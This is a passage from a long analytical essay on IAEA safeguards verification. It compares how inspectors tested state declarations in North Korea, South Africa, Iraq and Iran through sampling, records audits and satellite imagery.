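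A third inconsistency was the reprocessed fuel's burn-up, which the IAEA calculated to be higher than North Korea had stated. Fuel with a higher burn-up contains more plutonium, so this also suggested that North Korea had separated more than it declared.

None of these tests could measure how much plutonium North Korea had left undeclared. A wipe from a reprocessing campaign that produced 10 grams gives the same isotope ratios as a wipe from one that produced 10 kilograms. IAEA inspectors found two scenarios that fitted the results. In one, North Korea had reprocessed more IRT fuel than it admitted, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. In the other, it had taken many more rods out of the 5-megawatt reactor and might have several kilograms. In January 1993 an IAEA team told North Korean officials that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according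 to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

North Korea offered explanations for most of this. It said waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, which would explain the odd isotopes. It also said the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel, because the way the control rods were arranged had weakened the reaction on one side of the core. It maintained that nearly all the original fuel was still in the reactor.

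Specialists accepted part of this. Burn-up at the center of such a core is several times higher than at the edge, so outsiders have difficulty calculating the history of a few rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies would disappear if North Korea's description of the reactor was true. But North Korea provided few operating records to support it, and the officials did not think it could explain the glove boxes. Old waste might well mix with newer waste in a tank, but it has no obvious route into a cabinet for purified plutonium, in a building that North Korea began only around 1987. Plutonium from 1975 would also have had an americium ratio of about 1.3 by 1992. Even a trace of it would have made a sample look older than 1990, so it could not have produced the 1991 date.

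### The two waste sites

To find out how much plutonium was missing, the agency needed to find the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. By that figure, the declared campaign would have produced about 20 cubic meters, and a campaign that yielded 10 kg would have produced 2,000 cubic meters, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

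In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that were missing from North Korea's initial report. The sites became known as the Old Waste Site and Building 500, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023).

The Old Waste Site had a concrete structure with round and square openings for liquid and solid waste. Soviet-supplied research reactors commonly had waste stores with this layout, and the agency was familiar with one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later images the North Korean site was covered with soil, with trees and shrubs planted on top and the access road gone. The waste store North Korea had declared, just across the road, was new and barely used.

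Building 500 stood about 150 meters east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, behind a small ridge. Early images showed two stories, and trenches that might have held pipes from the laboratory. Later images showed one story, because someone had piled earth around the lower one. Two IAEA officials had visited the building in September 1992, before the agency had the images. North Korean staff told them it had a single story. The officials saw some military equipment and nothing nuclear, but they had brought no instruments that could have detected a basement.

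Accounts differ on when North Korea hid the sites. An American official told Albright that it did so shortly before inspections began, while Blix said that the earth and trees at the Old Waste Site dated from the autumn of 1992. If Blix was right, North Korea did that work after the agency had begun to question its figures.

The images were strong evidence of concealment, but they could not show what was in the tanks or how much. North Korea could also object that they came from a hostile government, but the IAEA had a good reply. Its own samples had raised doubts about the declaration by July, months before it saw the images, and had implied that there was waste still to be found.

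### The special inspection and the treaty withdrawal

After Blix's visit in May 1992, North Korea invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, declared or not. It withdrew the offer when the agency asked to return to Building 500, go below the floor and take samples. It said that Building 500 and a second site the agency wanted to inspect were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. The agency first sought an informal visit, which it thought would be easier for North Korea to accept. After two months of talks in Vienna and Pyongyang, the agency requested special inspections of both sites on 9 February 1993, using the authority that its Board of Governors had reaffirmed a year earlier after Iraq.

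The Board met in closed session later that month. In the PNNL history, a former official recalls that governors had never before been presented with the evidence against a particular state. One image showed the waste site, and the next showed grass and trees. On 25 February the Board decided without a vote that access was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, which requires three months' notice. In a statement that the IAEA reproduced in full, the government called the intelligence an American fabrication and argued that a country technically at war could not open its military sites to inspectors, because one demand would lead to another. The United States and South Korea had just resumed a large joint military exercise.

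North Korea's worry about setting a precedent had some merit, since any state has real secrets at its military bases. The agency offered to discuss ways to protect those secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. But it could hardly accept a site's military status as a reason to refuse inspection, because a government could then hide anything by moving soldiers in.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The breaches Blix listed were refusals of access and information, and the Board added that the agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but attached no penalty.

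North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, but then let inspectors do only part of their work. In August 1993 it said it would accept a team only to change the tapes and batteries in the agency's cameras, according to Blix's report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). By December Blix was telling the Board that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared plants. When inspectors returned to the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, they were surprised to find a second reprocessing line nearly finished.

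### The 1994 unloading

The fuel in the reactor was another source of evidence about what had happened. American intelligence knew that the reactor had been shut down for a long period in 1989, and suspected that North Korea had used the time to remove and replace fuel. North Korea said that almost all the fuel rods had been in the reactor since 1986.

The agency could have tested this claim when the reactor next changed its fuel. The core held about 7,700 rods in 812 channels, and inspectors wanted to set aside a few hundred from chosen positions and measure their burn-up. Original rods would have up to eight years of irradiation, and replacements from 1989 no more than five. Inspectors needed to know each rod's position because a lightly irradiated rod could be either an original from the edge of the core or a replacement from nearer the center.

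On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading the reactor without the measures the agency had asked for. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but would not let them select rods. It offered samples from the storage pond instead. The agency refused, because by then the rods would be mixed up and the measurements meaningless.

North Korea had said that removing the fuel would take two months, but with a new machine and work around the clock, it had removed almost half by 27 May. Blix warned that day that the chance to select rods would be gone "within days", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*. On 2 June the agency announced that the chance was gone, and by mid-June the reactor was nearly empty.

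North Korea's refusal of the test adds to the suspicion about 1989 but does not settle the question. If the fuel was the original core, the result would have supported North Korea's account, so it had an obvious reason to agree. But it may have thought that leaving the question open would help it more in its talks with Washington. The test can no longer be done, because North Korea reprocessed the fuel in 2003.

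### How much plutonium was missing

The evidence that the declaration was false is strong. North Korea declared one reprocessing campaign, but neither the dates nor the isotopes from the samples fit that. The tests have different weaknesses, and no single innocent explanation accounts for all the results.

Estimates of how much plutonium North Korea separated are much weaker. The best known is Albright's estimate that it may have separated 6 to 13 kg before inspections began. He based this on how much fuel North Korea could have removed during the 1989 reactor shutdown.

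| Step | If half the core came out | If the whole core came out |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed | 25 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Plutonium per tonne | 0.285 kg | 0.285 kg |
| Plutonium in the fuel | about 7 kg | about 14 kg |
| Plutonium separated, at 90 percent recovery | about 6 kg | about 13 kg |

Only the second row is based on the IAEA's samples. Their plutonium was slightly more than 97.5 percent plutonium-239, which implies a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, and that burn-up gives the figure of 0.285 kg. The first row is a guess based on how much fuel North Korea could have unloaded during the 1989 shutdown. The U.S. defense secretary had said publicly that the shutdown lasted 100 days, but another American official later told Albright that it was closer to 70. Albright estimated from the speed of similar British machines that one unloading machine could have removed about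 half the core in that time, and two could have removed all of it. Nobody outside North Korea knew how many machines the country had in 1989.

The lower figure fits the reactor's history better. For a full core to reach that burn-up, the reactor would have had to run at about 55 percent of capacity from 1986 to 1989, and by American accounts it worked badly for the first year and a half.

Albright presented the range as the most credible upper bound, and gave the 100 grams that North Korea had declared as the lower bound. The evidence was therefore consistent with anything from slightly more than 100 grams, enough for a laboratory experiment, to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs. Albright also warned that published estimates may be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated. Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* likewise describes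 a figure of up to 10 kg as a contested worst case. That figure includes 1 to 2 kg that some American agencies thought had come from IRT fuel, whereas the IAEA's scenario allowed a few tens of grams from that source.

### An unresolved discrepancy

Nobody has ever resolved the discrepancy. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. It did not have to open the waste sites until work on the new reactors was well advanced, which in practice meant waiting at least five years. According to Fischer, Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not let it separate more. That seems a reasonable bargain, but it left the agency unable to check the initial report.

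The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks with no progress on the main issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years of full cooperation to verify the initial report, but North Korea would not discuss the work. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. According to Carlson's *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), a second freeze, from 2007 to 2009, covered the same five facilities as the first. It also ended before North Korea had made a full declaration. No IAEA inspector has worked in the country since April 2009. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) restates that the agency has been unable to verify the declarations. North Korea has repeatedly rejected the agency's authority,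 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

Satellite images have since contradicted one part of North Korea's account. In March 2023 the IAEA saw that someone had stripped the soil and plants from a site north of the Radiochemical Laboratory, apparently the Old Waste Site, exposing tanks for liquid waste and compartments for solid waste. North Korea had insisted thirty years earlier that the site had nothing to do with nuclear work. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that North Korea seems to have dug it up to reopen the vaults, and is building what looks like another one 100 meters away. Waste from around 1990 may still be there, though new waste or further digging could make it harder to interpret.

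The reactor's graphite blocks also hold some evidence, because they stay in place when the fuel changes and neutrons slowly alter the isotopes of their trace elements. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) shows how inspectors could use graphite samples to estimate all the plutonium the reactor has ever made. Researchers have demonstrated the method on graphite from a British reactor. Inspectors would need access before anyone dismantles the North Korean reactor. The method gives a lifetime total, so it would not show directly whether fuel came out in 1989, but inspectors could compare that total with any future North Korean declaration.

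The missing plutonium matters less to the size of North Korea's arsenal than it once did. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate the country's 2020 plutonium stock at about 40 kg if it removed no fuel before 1994, and about 46 kg if it replaced the whole core in 1989. Each figure is uncertain by at least 8 kg, so the plutonium that caused the 1993 crisis would now fall within the margin of error.

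## South Africa in 1991 and Iraq in 2002: declarations that proved largely true

South Africa's 1991 accounts of its enriched uranium to the IAEA turned out to be true even though the figures did not add up, whereas North Korea's false plutonium figures from about the same time added up exactly. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 was also largely true about nuclear work, but the U.S. government dismissed it within two weeks.

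### South Africa's enrichment accounts

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and delivered its initial report on 30 October. Its reactors had been under IAEA safeguards since they were built, but its enrichment plants at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, had not. A pilot plant there had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989, and a larger one made low-enriched fuel for a power station. Former IAEA staff recall in the PNNL history that South Africa declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. African states were pressing for answers at the IAEA's General Conference, which asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

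Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium in the store, but that tested only correctness. To test completeness, they had to work out how much the pilot plant had ever produced, and it had stopped running in February 1990.

They began with a balance. An enrichment plant divides its feed into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, so the uranium-235 has to end up in one or the other:

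uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

A gap could mean hidden product, but this balance is very sensitive to errors in measuring the depleted uranium. Suppose, using round numbers that are not South Africa's, that a plant makes 100 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium and leaves depleted uranium at 0.3 percent. It needs about 21.8 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 155 kg of uranium-235. About 90 kg of the uranium-235 goes into the product and 65 kg into the depleted uranium. Even if nobody has taken anything, mismeasuring the depleted uranium by a tenth puts the balance out by 6.5 kg. By the time the plant has made 400 kg of product, the same error amounts to 26 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity.

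The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that South African staff had measured the enriched product well by the standards of the time, but had no formal quality control for measurements of the depleted uranium, because managers thought it was worth little. Managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment for a stocktaking. When the inspectors calculated balances for the two plants, both showed an "apparent discrepancy". The agency did not publish the size of either discrepancy.

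### Fifteen years of operating records

South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors said these were not enough, and they also received the plant's accounting records, its electricity consumption since 1980 and the history of all nuclear material flows, including imports. A safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. Demetrius Perricos, a senior member of the team, says in the PNNL history that the agency could assess whether the declaration was complete only because South Africa had kept so many records.

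The inspectors cross-checked records of transfers between plants, feed and product registers, electricity use, and logs of which parts of the plant were running. A government could rewrite a product register fairly easily, but it would be much harder to make the new register agree with each month's power consumption and equipment failures over fifteen years.

The team also checked that the records were as old as they seemed. South Africa would not let the archive leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take a few sample pages. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the pages, and all got the right dates. One inspector, who reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator, told PNNL that he never doubted the records because he came to recognize the quirks of the people who had written them. This evidence is subjective, but it would have been hard to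 fake.

By September 1993 the team had made four more visits. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that a closer look at particular periods, including shutdowns, had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The team had also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its operating history and some chemical losses specific to its process. The result was consistent with the declared amount. This estimate is probably the better evidence, since it should depend much less on the badly measured depleted uranium.

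The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. It left the larger plant's discrepancy for later because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. South Africa also withheld shipping documents and would not name the countries that had sold it uranium outside safeguards, so the inspectors could not compare its import figures with the sellers' records. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, 2010 was the first year for which the agency drew its broader conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

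Inspectors could not have determined from the discrepancy alone whether South Africa was honest. They learned more from seeing it shrink as they examined more records. In North Korea, each new kind of measurement added another contradiction, and the government refused the access that might have resolved them.

### What South Africa left out

South Africa's 1991 report declared its uranium accurately but did not disclose what the uranium had been used for. The country had built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1989 and had made the uranium core of a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered them dismantled. The state arms company, Armscor, melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation, finishing on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. Armscor's bomb factory, known as the Circle, therefore held none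 of this uranium when the initial report was due, and South Africa did not list the factory. The treaty did not require new members to reveal past weapons work.

Inspectors visited or asked about several places connected with the program before they knew that it had existed.

| Place | What South Africa said by September 1992 | What emerged in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert | An air force building for storage and repairs | Two shafts for underground nuclear tests, completed in 1976 and 1977 |
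| Building 5000, Pelindaba | A general-purpose facility of a disbanded reactor group | The weapons program had built a facility for chain-reaction experiments, apparently this one |
| A site near Mossel Bay | Chosen for a research reactor, then abandoned | The planned reactor was to be capable of making plutonium and tritium, which can boost a bomb's yield |

The agency itself had chosen Vastrap, based on information it had received. Its team saw the building, noted a large concrete ramp on the floor and took environmental samples. It then reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. That was literally correct, because South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test.

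Perricos says the agency would have had to bring up the weapons program itself if South Africa had not, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its one research reactor could explain. If so, the accurate part of the declaration was enough to reveal what was missing. But he was recalling this many years later, and the agency's 1992 report contains no public hint of such a suspicion.

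De Klerk announced the former program to parliament on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy its documents, and they finished the day before the speech. Enough records survived for an audit, in which the inspectors traced the highly enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to Armscor and back, and concluded that all of it had returned. They also matched identification numbers on the remaining bomb parts with the logbook for each weapon.

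The agency could not check how staff took apart the first device or how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used, because nobody had recorded either. South Africa had regarded this uranium as ordinary metal. The agency could accept these gaps more easily than a gap in the account of highly enriched uranium. It recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining records after three months, since they could help someone build a bomb. Perricos recalls filling trucks with the papers and burning them in the desert. Destroying the records was sensible, but nobody can now repeat the audit from the originals.

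South Africa also gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the old program. By September 1993 the agency had carried out more than 150 inspections there, and the government had let inspectors into every place they asked to see.

### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Iraq's record, which included four different declarations in 1991, was much worse than South Africa's. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, before military strikes, and they returned on 27 November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441. The resolution gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

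Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Six of the seven nuclear volumes described the program before 1991. In the seventh, which covered the years since, Iraq maintained that it had abandoned the program in April 1991 and had used radioactive materials only in medicine, farming and industry.

In January the IAEA (2003) reported that the account of the old program matched both Iraq's 1998 declaration and the agency's own understanding. The account was still incomplete because Iraq added nothing on how far it had got with bomb design and centrifuges or how much foreign help it had received, questions that had been open since 1998. The same month, inspectors found about 2,000 pages, mostly on enriching uranium with lasers, in the home of a former nuclear employee. The papers contained little new information, but they showed that Iraq had not collected all the relevant documents.

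Hans Blix, who now headed the UN commission for Iraq's other weapons, said that without evidence on the old questions, no one could be confident that banned materials were gone, according to PBS (2002). The U.S. secretary of state, Colin Powell, called the declaration "a catalogue of recycled information and flagrant omissions". RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2002) quotes the American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, as saying Iraq was trying to deceive when it denied having weapons programs.

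The complaint about omissions was fair, at least for the period before 1991, but the complaint about recycling was much weaker. A government that had done no nuclear weapons work for eleven years would have had little to submit except its old account, and a government with a secret program would probably have submitted the same thing. Outsiders could therefore learn almost nothing from the text about whether the government that wrote it had a secret program.

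### What inspectors found by March 2003

Between November and March, the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, most of them unannounced. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says that Iraq opened every site the agency asked to see, including presidential compounds, without delay. Tests of river samples were sensitive enough to detect permitted isotopes from hospitals. Much of the industry that a revived program would have needed had decayed.

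The inspectors also followed up suspicions that other governments had raised. The best known concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy between 2000 and 2002, which might have served as centrifuge parts. Iraq said they were for copies of an imported 81 mm rocket. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a briefing by its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, describes how inspectors tested this explanation. They examined rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Later committees had changed the tolerances as the project struggled. The agency concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

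Iraq was nevertheless breaking UN rules by trying to buy the tubes, because Resolution 687 also banned parts for conventional arms. Its suspicious behavior came from this violation rather than the one suspected.

Several governments had also passed on documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were forged. Anyone who trusted them would have thought Iraq had lied by not declaring the sale, which never took place.

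ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. The agency wanted another two to three months before giving credible assurance. It withdrew its staff on 17 March because an American-led invasion was about to begin.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team, searched the country using captured documents and freer access to scientists. It judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapons design since 1991. It also found that Iraq's ability to restart the program had steadily declined, according to the key findings reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. The IAEA's provisional conclusion was therefore right, and so was the central claim of Iraq's nuclear declaration.

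The skeptics were partly right. The group also found that Saddam Hussein had at first tried to conceal the entire nuclear program and had wanted to keep its expertise. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry that summarized the group's report, Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild such weapons. PBS (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the group when it issued its report, said Saddam had also wanted the world to think Iraq had more capability than it did. Inspectors are unlikely to believe a government's denials when that government wants its enemies to doubt them.

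### Proving that nothing is there

Some true statements leave nothing for an inspector to measure. In 1998 Iraq had 228 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in nuclear bombs, under IAEA seal. By 2002 it had removed 32 tonnes, which it said had mostly gone to cement plants for blasting rock. The agency checked Iraq's records and found traces of HMX at the sites where Iraq said it had stored it. But it had no technical means of confirming how much Iraq had used, because HMX is destroyed when it explodes.

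Interviews were also hard to interpret. Iraqi scientists at first refused to speak without an official present, then asked to have their interviews taped, and only two eventually agreed to talk privately and without a recording. They looked like they had something to hide, but people frightened of Saddam might have behaved the same way even if they had nothing to reveal.

How much a failed search should reassure an outsider depends on what the outsider believed beforehand. Let p be the initial probability that a state has a hidden program, and d the chance that inspectors would find signs of it if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability falls to:

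p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose inspections had an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden program if one existed, a figure chosen for illustration, and they found nothing. An observer who initially put the probability of a hidden program at 50 percent should lower it to about 17 percent. An observer who began at 90 percent, because Iraq had lied so often, should lower it only to about 64 percent. To bring the second observer down to 17 percent, the inspections would need a 98 percent chance of finding a program. Iraq's record could therefore lead two reasonable governments to disagree about the same inspections, and Iraq could do little about that record in three months.

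Even so, the American position on nuclear weapons was too confident. By 1998 the IAEA had dismantled the old program and removed all the weapon-usable material, which was a good reason to start with confidence well below 90 percent. Inspectors are also more likely to find a uranium enrichment program, which uses specialized equipment and leaves telltale particles, than a small stock of bacteria. The US State Department's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002) opens with examples concerning bacterial growth media and missile fuel. Those were legitimate questions but weak evidence of a nuclear program.

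The IAEA did not expect to remove all doubt. It planned to keep monitoring Iraq with cameras, air samplers and unannounced inspections after giving its assurance, partly because of Iraq's record. Monitoring could not have proved what Iraq had done between 1998 and 2002, but it would have made restarting a program harder and would not have depended on Iraq's word.

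## Iran: undeclared enrichment sites and the limits of its regulator's reports

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 493 inspections there and concluded that the nuclear material Iran had declared was still in peaceful use. Iran makes both points in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a reply to its critics that the agency circulated to members, and both seem to be true. But since 2002, exiles, foreign governments and the agency's own samples have exposed several sites where Iran did undeclared nuclear work. Since June 2025 inspectors have also been unable to check most of the material Iran did declare.

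### Who writes Iran's reports

Article 7 of the agreement, which the IAEA published, makes the government of Iran responsible for the national system of accounts. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) does this work and also runs the plants. *Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI)*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI, lists divisions for research, power plants, fuel production, planning and nuclear regulation. The regulator is therefore part of the same organization as the operators it regulates, and the head of that organization is also a vice president of Iran.

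The regulator's main job is to prevent accidents. *Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (2002), a paper for a nuclear industry symposium, describes the regulator's duties as writing and enforcing standards for plant safety and radiation protection. Those duties would not lead it to search for plants the government had kept secret. Iran's arrangement also seems to fail INFCIRC/153's test of whether plant operators are functionally independent of the accounting system.

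Moving the regulator out of the AEOI would make it better at catching a careless operator, but more senior officials decide what to tell the IAEA. In October 2025 the AEOI's head, Mohammad Eslami, said the Supreme National Security Council judges whether cooperation with the IAEA complies with Iranian law, according to Eghtesad Online's *Interaction with IAEA in Conformity with Iran’s Parliamentary Law* (2025). The council bases its judgment on the AEOI's reports.

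Whether the regulator could have known about the secret work depends on the site. The first two sites that outsiders exposed, Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop, belonged to the AEOI, so some people there knew that its reports to the IAEA were incomplete. If the regulator's staff knew too, they could have complained only to the head of the AEOI, which was building the plants. The sites that came to light after 2018 mostly belonged to a weapons program under the defense ministry. The regulator's staff may never have heard of them, and so could have prepared an incomplete report in good faith.

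### Natanz and Kalaye Electric, 2002–2003

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. The group thought it was a fuel factory. That December, Albright's institute used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003, after about two years of construction. They found a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and underground halls that would hold more than 50,000.

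Iran replied that it had broken no rule by building the plant without telling anyone. This was at least arguable, because the old 180-day reporting rule had applied to Iran until that month, when it accepted the newer rule that states must report a plant once they decide to build it.

Iran also said it had developed the centrifuges through simulations and mechanical tests, without any uranium. Specialists doubted that a country would build thousands of them before testing one with uranium gas. If Iran had run such a test, it had used uranium missing from its accounts.

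The agency therefore asked to see a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, an AEOI subsidiary that was outwardly a watch factory. Iran said that the workshop had only made centrifuge parts. It let inspectors into part of the premises in March 2003 and all of the premises in May, but did not allow them to take samples until August. By then workers had refurbished the workshop, which Iran said was being converted from a storage space into a laboratory.

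The wipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, some of it about 36 percent uranium-235. The particles matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. In October 2003, shortly before a deadline set by the Board of Governors, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The gas came from a shipment Iran had bought from China in 1991 and kept out of its accounts until 2003. Inspectors had earlier noticed that 1.9 kg of the shipment was missing, and Iran had blamed leaking valves. Iran also admitted that its centrifuge program had begun in 1985, so it had kept the program secret for about 17 years.

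Iran insisted that it had not made the highly enriched uranium and that the particles had arrived on secondhand parts from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts came from, gave the agency components for comparison, and the results on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles. Particles on a used machine may therefore come from another country's enrichment work.

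The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February.

### Fordow and the date of a decision

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for years. Iran had probably learned that the site had been discovered. The plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. When inspectors arrived in late October, they found halls for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed yet. That many centrifuges would be far too few to fuel a power station, but enough to make highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

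Iran said it needed a backup plant in case someone bombed Natanz. The danger was real, since Israel and the United States bombed both plants in 2025. But fear of attack better explains why Iran built the backup inside a mountain than why it did not tell the agency about it.

Iran also argued that it had reported Fordow early. In March 2007 it told the agency that it was going back to the old rule, and by its account it decided to build Fordow later that year. It planned to start the plant in 2011, so if the old rule applied, no report was due until roughly 2010 or 2011.

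The agency replied that Iran could not legally drop the newer rule on its own. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) restates the argument that Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and that Article 39 of its agreement allows changes only if both sides agree.

The evidence about timing damaged Iran's case even more. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. If Iran decided before March 2007 to build an enrichment plant there, it broke the newer rule while it still accepted it. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) argue in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that Iran did decide before then. They write that Fordow began as part of Iran's early weapons program, which designed it to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapon-grade material. By their account, Iran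 hid the project for at least six years.

The dispute continues. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the newer rule again in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the rule and the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. Iran has since announced several new reactors without giving the agency design information. It maintains that the newer rule was a voluntary measure tied to the deal. According to the agency, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and this type of agreement that does not apply the rule.

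### Four undeclared locations

In January 2018 Israeli agents took much of the archive of Iran's former weapons program from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment in a yard at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there from early November. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site in February 2019. They sampled two more sites in 2020, and the agency also reexamined Lavisan-Shian, a Tehran site it had visited in 2004.

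| Location | What the IAEA believes Iran did there | What inspectors found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilled a disc of natural uranium metal into flakes and processed them, 2003 | Nothing they could sample, because Iran had cleared and leveled the site by 2004 | The city took the land for an expressway |
| Varamin | Processed uranium ore and converted uranium in a pilot plant, 1999–2003 | Man-made uranium particles in 2020 | A sodium sulphate works that closed in 2004 |
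| Marivan | Tested explosives in preparation for using neutron detectors, 2003 | Depleted uranium particles in 2020 | A former mine where staff defused old munitions |
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both, 2009–2018 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium particles in 2019 | A yard for industrial goods and scrap |

Iran kept the Varamin plant secret for about twenty years and the storage site at Turquzabad for nine. Its clean-ups mostly failed. It demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004, but inspectors still found uranium in wipe samples sixteen years later. The clean-up at Lavisan-Shian seems to have worked better, because crews hauled away the rubble and Iran refused to let inspectors examine it.

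Some of the Turquzabad particles contained uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and is almost absent from natural uranium. Ore processing at Varamin therefore cannot explain at least some of the uranium. The agency thinks containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad, but it does not know where the enriched particles came from. It also thinks Iran moved some containers intact from Turquzabad to an unknown place in 2018, while Iran says it dismantled all of them on the spot. In August 2023 Iran promised information about their remains, but by February 2025 it had not provided any.

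Iran has changed its explanation for the particles. In June 2023 it said it had exhausted its efforts to find their origin. In 2025 it said its security services had found clues pointing to sabotage. Sabotage is conceivable, because Israel has attacked Iran's nuclear program, killed its scientists, and supplied much of the information that led inspectors to these places. But a saboteur would have had to plant particles at several sites, of types that matched the work supposedly done at each. Sabotage also does not explain why Iran landscaped the yard weeks after Netanyahu's speech.

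Iran's complaint about the agency's sources deserves more weight. Governments can pass on false evidence, as the forged documents about uranium from Niger showed in 2003. The agency has its own samples from three of the sites, so it does not have to rely entirely on the archive's account of them. It has no samples from Lavisan-Shian, so its detailed account of the metal disc must be based largely on documents and information from others.

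Iran's own records give some indirect support to that account. Between 1995 and 2000, the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, an AEOI facility in Tehran, made uranium metal in experiments that Iran did not declare at the time. In 2003 and 2004, Iran declared the metal and the leftover waste, and the agency put them under seal. In March 2022, inspectors watched Iran dissolve what it said was 302.7 kg of this uranium at a plant in Isfahan, and checked the amount themselves. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared.

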